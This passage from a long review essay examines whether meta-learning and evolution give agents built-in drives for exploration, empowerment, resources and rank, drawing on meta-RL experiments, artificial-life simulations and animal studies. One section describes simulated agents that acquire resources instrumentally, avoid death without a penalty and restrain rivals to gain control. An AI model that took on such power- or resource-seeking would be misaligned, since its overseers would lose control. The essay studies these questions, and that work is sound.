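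Suppose a forager of this kind happens to try an unfamiliar patch early in some lifetimes and goes back to it if the food is good. It ends those lifetimes with more food than it gets by staying put, so the outer loop makes the whole sequence more likely, including the risky first step. This works only if the patches stay the same for a while, the network retains what the forager found, and the outer loop credits early actions for food eaten much later.

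Researchers call the best possible version of this behaviour Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to each task it might be facing and updates these probabilities after every observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life, allowing for how each possible result would change its later choices. If h is everything it has observed so far, its reward for action a is just the task reward it expects:

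R(a, h) = E[ r | a, h ]

The formula contains no bonus for information, which has value only through the later rewards it makes possible. For example, take two slot machines. The old one pays one coin with probability 0.55. The new one also has a fixed probability of paying, but it could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. With one pull left, the old machine is better, by 0.55 to 0.5. With two pulls left, the agent can try the new machine and stay with it if it pays, which raises its estimated probability to 2/3, or otherwise switch to the old one:

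0.5 + (0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 1.108, against 2 × 0.55 = 1.10

So a Bayes-optimal agent tries the new machine when it has two pulls left but not when it has one.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks reach this ideal on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, all simple enough to calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour exactly. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. The networks also seemed to reach their answers in a similar way, since the researchers could translate a network's internal states into those of the optimal agent and recover nearly the same outputs. The reverse translation worked less well, probably because the networks stored more detail than they needed.

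If each machine either pays or doesn't, the optimal agent only has to remember its number of wins and losses on each one. Their sum is the number of times it has tried that machine, which is what a novelty bonus depends on. A network can therefore keep a record of what is unfamiliar and use it only to estimate payoffs.

Mikulik and colleagues say that their result requires a network that can represent the optimal behaviour and training that reaches it, and that these conditions may not hold in larger tasks. The result also depends on the usual objective of maximising average reward. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for this objective is indifferent between known odds and unknown odds that average to the same value. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to the difference. An outer loop with an unusual objective could therefore produce agents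 that seek or avoid uncertainty for its own sake.

### How training can fail to produce exploration

Memory-based agents explore only if their training lifetimes made it worthwhile. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) gave agents a choice of two arms. One always gave zero reward, and the other's average reward changed from one lifetime to the next and was usually negative. When that average varied little between lifetimes, or the rewards were too noisy to estimate it in the time available, the networks learned to take the safe arm every time. Longer lifetimes widened the range of conditions in which they explored. Near the edge of that range, among 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting point, some gave up exploring altogether and others explored and learned.

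The same pattern appeared in a maze with a small prize in a fixed place and larger prizes in uncertain places. Agents with short training lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small prize, while those with longer lifetimes searched the maze first. This agrees with the theory that exploration requires a long enough lifetime. None of these agents received a reward for novelty, but their training included a bonus for random behaviour, which the researchers gradually reduced.

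*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes a task in which training teaches the network to stop exploring. The first arm always gives a reward that is above average but not the best available. Early in training, the network doesn't reliably return to a better arm after finding one, so trying other arms lowers its total reward and the outer loop trains it to stop. It then never gets the experience from which it could have learned to exploit a discovery.

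RL² averaged a total reward of 56.1 on this task. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible payoff for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw, averaged 123.3. Norman and Clune got 127.7 by training one behaviour to exploit and another to explore, then combining them. They rewarded the exploring behaviour when it helped the exploiting one do better.

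On two navigation tasks where exploring also reduced reward at first, HyperX, a method that adds a novelty reward during training and gradually reduces it to zero, scored −0.2 and 0.07. The paper's own method, which rewards exploration for finding information that proves useful, scored 2.0 and 0.47. Of the two rewards, only the second was enough to get exploration started. An outer loop may need an incentive like this while it is training an agent, even if the finished agent can do without one.

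### Agents trained only to exploit

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested the conditions for exploration one at a time. They trained their agent, the three-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2, to predict the value of each action from recent actions, observations and rewards. The training objective included only task reward.

In the first task, the agent repeatedly chose among three slot machines. After each pull, all three had a 1 in n chance of being replaced, so a set lasted n pulls on average. Scores below are scaled so that random choices earn 0 and an oracle that always knows the best machine earns 1.

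| Average pulls per set of machines | Trained agent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

The agent's lead over Thompson sampling is less impressive than it looks, because that method aims for good results in the very long run. But the agent clearly learned to find good machines and stay with them. Its performance also depended on how much memory it had. With room for 1,024 tokens, the units in which a language model reads its input, it scored 0.704. It scored slightly higher with 256 tokens, at 0.792, but only 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32.

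Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory. Their scores don't quite establish this, because they measured exploration mainly through reward. When the machines change after every pull, nothing distinguishes them in advance, so every strategy gets the same average reward as random choice. An agent eager to try unfamiliar machines and an agent with no interest in them would both score about zero. This is also true of agents that forget each result at once. The experiment shows that exploring no longer increases reward under these conditions, but the agent might still have been exploring.

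The second task was a version of Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and earns more the faster it gets there. The agent scored 0.670 when each grid lasted 30 episodes on average, 0.254 with three episodes, and −0.050 with one. In one grid, it visited a fairly broad range of squares at first and later kept mostly to paths that led to the goal, although in some trials it never found the goal or wasted its time walking into walls.

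The third condition was credit for later rewards. When Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to value only the reward from the current episode, its score in the grid fell from 0.670 to 0.408. With the slot machines, the same change made no appreciable difference. This surprised them, because an agent that values only the reward from the current pull has no reason to gather information for the next one.

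They suggest that the language model's predictions vary in a way that reflects its uncertainty. A machine it has little data on would then sometimes look like the best one, much as in Thompson sampling, and the agent would try it without placing any value on the information. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that they have no theory to support it. If they are right, some exploration is a side effect of acting on uncertain guesses, rather than a drive or a means to later reward.

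The agent also had help. All of its training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random, so the outer loop had varied experience to train on, whatever actions the agent itself would have chosen. This avoids the problem Norman and Clune describe, in which an agent stops exploring before it has learned to use what it finds. The researchers also filled the agent's memory with episodes of random actions before each test. Their result is therefore good evidence that task reward can teach an agent to explore when something else supplies varied experience, but weaker evidence that an agent would learn to explore without that help.

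In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on their own attempts at puzzles. Each model had three tries at the same puzzle, could see its earlier tries, and was rewarded for the number of successes. After training on five kinds of game, including Minesweeper and Wordle, a 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2 on two kinds it had never trained on: finding a way through a maze and working out a hidden sequence. These models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, so they did not have to discover the idea of exploring from scratch.

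### Counting only the best of several tries

Exploration can also appear when the experimenter counts task reward differently. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) score a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) by the best result it would get in M tries.

In their simplest example, one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays 0. Arm A is the good one with probability 0.75. If p is the probability that the agent chooses A on any one try, the expected best result is

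J(p) = 0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)ᴹ] + 0.25 × [1 − pᴹ]

With one try, the best policy is always to choose A, which scores 0.75. With two tries, always choosing A still scores 0.75 because the second try adds nothing. The best policy chooses A 75% of the time and scores 0.81. With three tries, the best policy chooses A 63% of the time and scores 0.90. The agent mixes its choices only because doing so raises its expected reward.

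This is a crude form of exploration because each try is an independent draw from the same probabilities. An agent with a memory could try A and, if A failed, try the other arm, so it would always succeed within two tries.

Nishimori and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this principle, replacing M with an adjustable number m that need not be whole. On four simplified Atari games, it outperformed the standard algorithm PPO, even when PPO had a bonus for random behaviour or for novelty. The best values of m were only slightly above one, at 1.2 to 1.4. On Craftax, a larger game of survival and discovery, the new algorithm earned 11.87% of the maximum reward. PPO earned 9.31% without a bonus and 11.66% with a bonus for randomness, so the new objective worked about as well as that bonus. The researchers say their agents' behaviour in these games looked more like random variation than a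 purposeful search for information.

Such exploration should also fade. Once the agent is certain which arm gives the reward, J(p) becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is highest for any m when the agent always chooses that arm. A larger m only makes the agent slower to settle. The researchers set m by hand, but an outer loop could easily tune it. The loop would then be using a parameter unrelated to novelty to control how much an agent explores.

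### Telling a drive from a means

These experiments support an alternative to the prediction that outer loops build in curiosity. An outer loop that can shape memory and behaviour directly may select for the ability to explore when exploring is useful, without selecting for a lasting preference for the unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues' comparison also supports this alternative, since memory-based agents did better than agents with a learned reward as long as their actions stayed the same.

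The two predictions differ only when an agent still has something to learn but no time left to use it. On its last turn, an agent with a drive for information gain should still explore, while an instrumental explorer should not. Something must still be unknown for this difference to appear. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that rewards for information gain shrink to zero once an agent is sufficiently sure how its world works, so in a familiar world both agents would stop exploring.

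In the earlier example of two slot machines, a first pull of the new machine yields an average of 0.28 bits of information about how often it pays. An agent with a built-in reward of 0.2 per bit would value that pull at 0.5 + 0.056 = 0.556, slightly more than the 0.55 it expects from the old machine, so it would choose the new one even on its last pull. Thompson sampling complicates the test because it ignores the time remaining. An agent using it would choose the still-untried machine 45% of the time on any turn, including the last, without any reward for information.

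A second measurement distinguishes these two. Suppose the agent can also pull a lever that lowers its payoff by 0.01 and lights a lamp with some unknown probability. The lamp itself never affects any payoff.

| Agent | New machine, two pulls left | New machine, last pull | Lamp lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Tries it | Avoids it | Leaves it alone |
| Thompson sampling | Tries it 45% of the time | Tries it 45% of the time | Leaves it alone |
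| Reward of 0.2 per bit | Tries it | Tries it | Pulls it |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the extreme case, a knowledge-seeking agent that values only information. It would pull the lever no matter how much task reward it lost by doing so.

Psychologists already use the first half of this test on people. In the Horizon Task, a player first sees four results from two slot machines, often three from one and one from the other, and then gets either one free choice or six. With one choice, the player can't use what they learn from it. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled data from 1,392 people and found that players favoured the less familiar machine more strongly when they had six choices.

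Binz and Schulz gave the same games to memory-based agents, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to running the test on the products of an outer loop. These agents, too, chose the less familiar machine more often when six choices remained than when only one did, so at least part of their exploration was instrumental. But the comparison measures only the difference between the two conditions, so a small, constant preference for the unfamiliar could be present in both. The agents had also trained on the one-choice games, where any such preference reduced their reward, so the outer loop had ample opportunity to remove it.

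A harder test would be to train agents only in lives where information stays useful, then tell them they have one choice left. Lange and Sprekeler tested agents on lifetimes of a different length from those in training, and the agents earned less as the mismatch grew. However, the agents could observe only how much time had passed, so they couldn't know when their lives were about to be cut short. Their lower earnings could also have come from exploring either too much or too little. The harder test is impossible in Rentschler and Roberts's design, because every pull has the same chance of being the last with the current machines, so information might always turn out to be useful. Nobody appears to have run this test or added anything like the lamp.

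The result could well depend on the mix of training tasks. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a learner that chooses between two actions, each right in one of two situations. If the situations are about equally common in training, the learner learns to choose according to the situation. If one is much more common, the learner also acquires a fixed preference for the action that suits that situation, and keeps this preference in new settings where the action works badly. Similarly, an agent for which exploring nearly always helped during training might keep exploring when it no longer helps.

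On its last turn, such an agent would look as if it had a drive to explore, but its behavior is closer to a habit because exploring brings it no reward. Changing the agent's controls, as Zheng and colleagues did when they swapped left with right, should show whether it has a drive or a habit. An agent with a drive would still find unfamiliar places rewarding and could learn the new controls to reach them, while an agent with only the habit would have no reward to help it relearn how to explore.

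## Simulated agents that seek control, resources or rank

Most of the experiments so far concern exploration. Drives for control, resources and rank bear more directly on safety, and the evidence about them comes mainly from artificial life, the study of simple creatures in simulated worlds. In some simulations, a researcher programs the creatures to seek control and watches what they do. Only the others can show what selection produces, because their creatures inherit motives that mutate, and the motives that help them reproduce become more common.

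### The empowerment hypothesis

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. They suggested that evolution had produced organisms that behave as if maximising empowerment whenever they have no specific goal. Salge and colleagues call this the behavioural empowerment hypothesis.

The argument is that selection provides too little information to shape a separate response to every situation, because an animal makes an enormous number of decisions and selection acts only on their combined effect on survival and offspring. Evolution might instead have given animals a general way to tell good situations from bad, which each animal can apply with its own senses. Such a motive could have arisen because it solved one particular problem and persisted because it solved others. It should also remain useful when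 the body changes. A descendant with an extra limb could still use a preference for places where its actions have more effect, whereas a fixed pattern of muscle movements may no longer work. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward still worked after a change of controls for much the same reason.

This is a reasonable argument for general drives, but it doesn't single out empowerment. A drive for information gain is equally general and would work just as well after a change of body. Salge and colleagues accept that neither their work nor anyone else's has settled the question yet.

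Unlike curiosity, empowerment gives death the lowest possible value. Once an agent is dead, its actions can lead to only one outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid death without a separate penalty for dying.

The same calculation gives zero to a living agent that is paralysed or locked in a room where its actions have no effect it can detect. Ranking these cases by fitness would give a different result. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after spawning, so they give up all their control to produce offspring. The hypothesis is consistent with salmon because it covers only organisms without a specific goal, but this restriction makes it hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which organisms those are.

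Salge and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the organism calculates its empowerment, from a weak version, in which it only behaves as if it did. They propose only the weak version for living things. That version could be true without any drive for control, because an animal that had learned that having options is useful would behave in much the same way.

They describe a separate hypothesis that evolution increases organisms' empowerment by improving their senses and limbs. This could also be true if organisms had no drive to seek empowerment. A hawk can perceive and affect more of its surroundings than a worm can, whatever the hawk finds rewarding.

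### What agents do when researchers install the drive

In most studies of empowerment, researchers build the drive into the agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a small world of blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. Its twelve actions let it walk, pick up or put down a block, destroy the block it was carrying, or wait. Before each turn, it estimated how many places each action would let it reach in the following 15 steps. There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, so it tried 1,000 at random. It then took the action that left the most places within reach.

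The agent changed its world to suit how it could move. The first world was 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, and earth filled the bottom five layers. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. An agent that could fly dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could do neither usually stayed where it was, because it could not climb out of a hole. Being able to dig still added to this agent's empowerment, because the measure counts places the agent could reach even if it could never return.

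In an earlier version of the study, *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013), an agent choosing actions at random left the earth almost untouched, while the empowerment-driven agent had built something like a staircase after about 100 steps. The staircase therefore came from the drive and not merely from the available actions.

In the next world of the 2014 study, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground. Touching lava killed the agent, after which its attempts to move did nothing. The agent usually picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and walked across. It chose only its next action each time, although the sequence looks like a plan to reach the other side. Carrying the block and placing it each put more places within reach. The agent also kept clear of the lava, although nothing penalised it for dying.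 When the lava was free to spread, some agents built an island, some dug tunnels and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench.

Picking up the block is a simple case of acquiring a resource. The agent had no reward for possessing blocks and collected one because it increased its options. A drive for control can therefore produce resource-seeking as instrumental behaviour. This drive can also affect other agents, for better or worse. Salge and Polani point out that a second agent with a similar body could use the first one's staircase. But in the 2014 study, a flying agent usually had less empowerment in the world the climbing agent had built than in a world it had shaped itself.

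Each of these agents was given an exact model of its world. The researchers chose how far ahead it looked and which outcomes counted, and they counted only the agent's location. If they had also counted the arrangement of the blocks, moving blocks might have been valuable to the agent even when it opened up no new places. An evolutionary outer loop would have to get all of these choices roughly right before a drive for empowerment could help.

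Belikov describes how an empowerment-driven agent may spend all its time on a switch with many settings, because the switch is varied, predictable and easy to control. Two agents can get stuck together in a similar way. If one sends any of eight messages at random and the other always repeats it back, the sender gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence per exchange, but neither achieves anything.

Belikov proposes an experiment, with no results yet, in which such agents have a limited supply of energy. When it ran low, their movements would become unreliable, which would reduce their empowerment and give them a reason to leave the switch and find food. An animal that kept playing with a switch until it starved would leave few descendants, so if evolution built in a drive for empowerment, it probably also built in specific drives, such as hunger, that could override it.

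### Dominance without a reward for rank

Other agents make control harder, because what one agent does can disturb what another is trying to do. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, gave each agent a drive for its own empowerment and treated everyone else's actions as noise. When an agent controls and senses just one quantity, their measure reduces to

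E = ½ log₂ [ 1 + S / (N + I) ]

If an agent's effect on what it senses has strength 15 and its sensor has noise 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment when no other agents interfere. A neighbour that adds interference of 4 cuts this to 1 bit. An agent driven to seek empowerment therefore benefits from limiting how much others disturb it, even though it has no interest in their rank or behaviour.

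The simplest test used two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, sensed only its own angle, and chose its actions by looking 1.3 seconds ahead. Empowerment is high near the upright position because a pendulum is unstable there, so a small push can change its angle a lot. Shah and colleagues varied each agent's maximum turning force and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical.

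When one agent was much stronger, it tended to reach the top and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the two were similar in strength, both could reach the top together, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. If both were too weak, neither reached the top. In another version, one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own. The agent it helped could then stand upright with much less force than it needed when each maximised its own empowerment.

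Shah and colleagues describe the unequal outcome as a dominance hierarchy, but with two agents that only means that one restrains the other. The experimenters also decided which agent was stronger. They did not compare empowerment with a simple reward for standing upright, which might well have produced the same winner. The experiment does show that dominance can arise without being rewarded.

The larger test used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. The basic rules turned each agent towards the average direction of its neighbours, and each could add some steering of its own. Without the drive, the whole flock soon moved in one direction and its average empowerment fell, because the rules pulled any agent that turned away back into line. With the drive, the flock formed a band containing two streams that moved in opposite directions. The standard measure of alignment, which is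 1 when all agents share a heading, stayed close to 0 because the two streams cancelled out. An agent heading against its neighbours is probably like an upright pendulum, in that a small turn can grow into a large one.

In a flock of 100 agents that all acted to increase one leader's empowerment, the followers aligned with one another and the leader moved the opposite way. Shah and colleagues also discuss Charlesworth and Turner's agents, which tried to maximise the number of different views they might have in future. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. The two similar drives to keep options open had nearly opposite effects on group movement, partly because the agents sensed different things.

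In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), agents with no built-in drive for control and no reward for rank still learned to form and maintain dominance hierarchies. A hierarchy among artificial agents is therefore poor evidence that any of them has a drive for status.

### Populations whose motives evolve

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman published what is probably the best-known early simulation with heritable rewards. Their agents lived in a world of plants and predators and reproduced if they gathered enough energy. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The first rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The second chose actions, and the agent trained it to reach situations that the first network rated more highly. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) classes this as an early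 case of reward evolution, since the first network provides the reward and mutates between generations.

Selection acted on survival and reproduction, with no score set by the experimenters. Populations that combined evolution with learning did better than those with only one of them. The design was suited to evolving tastes for particular things, because the judging network's only input was the agent's present situation. The network could come to value the sight of a plant but not the unfamiliarity of a place. It could not calculate empowerment either, although it might have come to favour some visible sign of it.

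In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), John Batali and William Grundy argued that learning helps an animal only if it has an inborn way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness. They simulated agents in which this evaluation evolved together with behaviour. In some of the simulated worlds, the evaluations became accurate enough for learning to increase fitness. They also contained systematic distortions, which could make the agents' behaviour more adaptive than accurate evaluations would have. This agrees with the theory that the best reward for a limited learner may differ from fitness. But the agents evolved estimates of how useful particular actions were, rather than a general desire for control.

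Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, studied needs for energy and reproduction. Their agents lived on a line of 900 cells, where they could rest, move, jump, eat grass or mate. The researchers set the strength of each need with a formula, where R is the agent's energy and R₀ is its ideal level:

hunger = max[ (R₀ − R) / R₀, 0 ]

urge to mate = min[ 2R / R₀, 1 ]

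At a quarter of the ideal energy level, hunger is 0.75 and the urge to mate is 0.5. At the ideal level, hunger is 0 and the urge to mate is 1. Evolution could change how these signals affected behaviour, through 63 connection strengths in each agent's neural network. The connections from the two signals started at zero. For comparison, the researchers ran populations with both signals switched off.

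| Chance that grass appears in a cell at each step | Population without the signals | Population with the signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Dies out | Dies out |
| 1 in 200 | Dies out | Survives |
| 1 in 20 | Survives | Survives in larger numbers |

Agents with the signals evolved to look for food and avoid mating when they were short of energy, and to seek mates when they had plenty. Agents without the signals tried to mate with any neighbour they saw, even though an attempt used as much energy as chewing ten meals. However, switching off the signals also removed the agents' only information about their own energy, so the difference in behaviour may be due to the loss of that information rather than to a lack of motivation.

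The agents didn't learn during their lives, so the two needs influenced their actions as signals, not as rewards. The needs were also specific, and hunger fell to zero once an agent had enough energy, so the model could not produce a drive to accumulate resources without limit.

### Tastes for food, movement and company

More recent simulations combine heritable rewards with modern reinforcement learning. In Kanagawa and Doya's 2024 simulation, each agent inherited one reward weight for eating and one for the effort of moving. Agents with more energy had more children and lived longer. As expected, the weight on food became positive. The weights on movement formed two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. The strongly positive group was surprising because moving uses energy, and an agent rewarded for it may waste effort when looking for food.

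A reward for movement counts as a general drive because it isn't tied to any particular object. It may help in the way the theory predicts, since a newborn that likes to move is more likely to come across its first meal and so learn what food is worth. But it differs from a drive for control because it rewards effort even when the effort changes nothing. The movement reward was also smaller when food was sparser and when the researchers periodically moved the food around.

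*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators. Both species inherited reward weights for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, but every newborn had to learn its behaviour from scratch. In most of the five runs, each lasting about 480 prey generations, the prey evolved to dislike the sight of predators. In two runs, most prey liked the sight of predators. These prey also strongly liked other prey, which may have protected them by keeping them in groups. In another run, a sociable lineage and a fearful one lived side by side until the fearful one became more numerous.

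In all five runs in which the population survived, the agents evolved to like the sight of pits rather than fear them, even though falling into one took away 10 units of energy. Selection favored this taste because food tended to build up around pits, and agents that were good at foraging could survive several falls.

When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators large mouths, which made hunting easier, the predators' weight on eating tended to become negative. In one run, the predators had high weights on eating and on seeing prey, and they died out after the number of prey fell sharply. The researchers suggest that a weaker appetite helped the other predators hunt sustainably. The evidence comes from only a few runs, but it suggests that selection can work against a drive to acquire resources when acquiring too much destroys the supply.

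Selection can also weaken innate urges that a designer has put in. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes evolved robots whose designers had initially set the influence of hunger on exploration at 0.6. After evolution it was 0.48, 0.13 and −0.19 in three runs. The inborn reflex to avoid obstacles also weakened in every run. These numbers controlled the choice between behaviours and were not rewards, but they give some reason to doubt that evolution will always strengthen a plausible drive.

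### Power and cooperation

Kathryn Merrick and co-workers have come closest to simulating the evolution of a motive called power. They borrowed power, achievement and affiliation from human psychology and defined each motive by the size of payoff an agent prefers: large for power, moderate for achievement and small for affiliation. Agents with different motives therefore perceive the same game differently and may make different choices. In an evolutionary version, agents played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and the mix of motives in the population could change over generations.

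The researchers supplied all three motives, so these simulations can show which one does best in a given game but not whether selection would produce any of them. The label "power" is also a little misleading, because an agent with this motive prefers large payoffs whether or not they bring influence over others. If payoffs determine fitness, it would not be surprising for such a motive to spread.

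Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, allowed more freedom in what agents could find rewarding. Groups of five agents collected apples in two games. In Cleanup, apples grew only if someone left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned that player no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back only where others remained nearby, so overpicking ruined the orchard. On top of the reward for apples, each agent had a small neural network that turned all five players' recent rewards into an extra reward. Evolution set the network's weights, so other players' success could raise an agent's own reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

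The outcome depended on what the outer loop scored. Without the extra reward, groups finished with total scores of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. With random partners and a separate reward network for each agent, judged by that agent's own score, groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Groups did very well when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another, or when partners were random but all five players shared one reward network that the outer loop judged by the group's total.

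In Cleanup, the successful networks seem to have made agents enjoy other players' rewards. The Harvest networks were more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to discourage one another from picking too much. The rewards these networks gave depended on other agents' success rather than on apples as such, so they are fairly general, but the drive is social, not a wish for control or rank.

The same experiment hints at how a drive for rank might evolve. An agent could give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points. In Harvest, agents with their own reward networks did this more often than agents with a shared network based on recent rewards. If selection compares each agent with the average of its population, the benefit of fining depends on population size. In this experiment's population of 50, an agent that fines another loses 1 point but lowers the average by 51/50 = 1.02, so it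 gains just 0.02 relative to the average. In a population of five, it would gain 9.2. Competition in a small population could therefore select strongly for harming rivals, and perhaps for a built-in liking for being ahead of them. Wang and colleagues did not test for such a liking, and agents might have fined others simply to protect their apples.

### What would count as evidence

No simulation has yet shown directly that an outer loop selects a drive for empowerment when it scores agents on something else. Nobody appears to have included empowerment among the candidates in such a search. The closest result is the evolved weight that Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba found for agency, which is only loosely related to empowerment. Some researchers have used empowerment as the score, for instance to decide which sensors an agent should keep when each one carries a penalty. Their work shows what selection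 for empowerment produces, but it doesn't test whether a drive for empowerment evolves under other scores.

Salge and colleagues propose evolving agents for other objectives and checking whether their empowerment rises over the generations. This would be a good test of whether evolution makes organisms better able to influence their world, but it would not show that they find influence rewarding. Their empowerment could also rise because they evolve better bodies or learn that control is useful.

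An adequate experiment would score agents only on food or offspring. Their reward functions would include heritable weights on empowerment, novelty, stored energy, rank, and specific things such as food. Every weight would start at zero and could become negative, and evolution would also set how many time steps ahead empowerment is calculated. A second set of populations would have the same weights but reproduce at random, to show how far the weights drift without selection. A third set would have agents that can plan well or remember a great deal. If a drive for empowerment makes up for a learner's limits, that drive should be weaker in these agents.

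The researchers would then need to separate the drive from its usual benefits. They could adapt the lamp test for curiosity by giving newborn agents a panel of switches that turns lamps on and off in many combinations but never affects food, safety or offspring. Only agents with a drive for empowerment should keep returning to the panel after learning that it is useless. In similar tests, the researchers could offer agents more energy than they could ever use, or a high rank that brings no advantage in food or mating.

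## Curiosity and status-seeking in animals and people

Natural selection is an outer loop that has already run for hundreds of millions of years, so researchers can examine what it produced. They can't read an animal's reward function directly, but they can adapt the lamp test to see whether the animal still wants something that brings it no benefit.

### Information that an animal cannot use

*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) describes a test of this kind on two rhesus macaques. On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets, waited a few seconds and got either a large or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One colour was followed by a shape that revealed which drink was coming, and the other by a random shape. Within a few days,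 one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

Advance notice might have let the monkeys prepare for the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks to better enjoy a large drink. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which another shape always revealed the size of the drink later in the wait. The monkeys could prepare equally well whichever colour they chose, but both still preferred to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

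These monkeys gave up no water for the information, but in 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin reported that monkeys will sacrifice some water to learn the result of a gamble early. In 2010 Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall offered pigeons two options. On 20% of trials, the first option showed a colour that guaranteed food, and on the other 80% it showed a colour that ruled food out. The second option gave food half the time, and its colours carried no information. The pigeons preferred the first option, although it fed them less than half as often.

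The animals may choose this way because they enjoy looking forward to something good, rather than because they have a drive for information. Suppose the large drink is 3 units, the small one is 1, and the pleasure of waiting equals the square of the expected amount. An informative shape then gives a pleasure of 9 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 5. A random shape leaves the monkey expecting 2 units, which gives a pleasure of 4. The monkey therefore prefers the informative shape even though it places no value on knowledge. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops a much fuller model of this kind. That model accounts for a later experiment in which monkeys preferred a target that was always informative to one that was informative half the time, and preferred that one to a target that never was.

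The two explanations make different predictions about bad news. An animal with a drive for information should want to know early whether a painful shock is coming, while an animal that enjoys anticipating good outcomes might prefer not to know. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that their experiment can't identify the mechanism.

They also recorded from 47 cells, which they presumed to be dopamine neurons because of their electrical behaviour. Such neurons fire when things turn out better than expected, and many researchers think this signal trains the rest of the brain. The cells responded to news of a large drink, as earlier work had found. They also fired more when the informative target appeared than when the uninformative one did, although both led to the same amount of water. In the monkey whose preference varied from day to day, this difference tended to be larger on days when it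 chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44).

So information, or the anticipation it allows, feeds into the same signal as water. Its value could still be learned rather than inborn, because dopamine neurons respond to learned value as well as to primary reward. The usual test, whether a preference fades once it stops leading to anything, can't be applied here because the informative shapes continued to precede water on every trial. The older observations of monkeys that worked for a look out of a window, and of infants that explore soon after birth, are better evidence for an inborn motive because they involve no food or drink.

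### Inherited differences in exploration

If selection sets the strength of curiosity, relatives should resemble each other in how readily they explore. The best-studied case is the great tit, a common European songbird.

*Epigenetics of Animal Personality* describes how a Dutch team measured exploration in birds. The team took nestlings from the wild at ten days old, raised them by hand and tested them one to two months after hatching. Each bird entered an unfamiliar room with five artificial trees. It scored 10 if it visited four of them within a minute and 0 if it had not done so within ten minutes. It got up to 10 more points for its reactions to two strange objects in its cage, a Pink Panther figure and a small battery. The team then bred the fast explorers with each other, and did the same with the slow ones.

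In 2003 Piet Drent and colleagues reported that the two lines had moved steadily apart over four generations of this breeding, with a realised heritability of 54%. This means that if the chosen parents score 4 points above average, their offspring should score about 0.54 × 4 = 2.2 points above it. Because the team had raised the first generation by hand and the lines diverged so quickly, genes must account for a good part of the difference.

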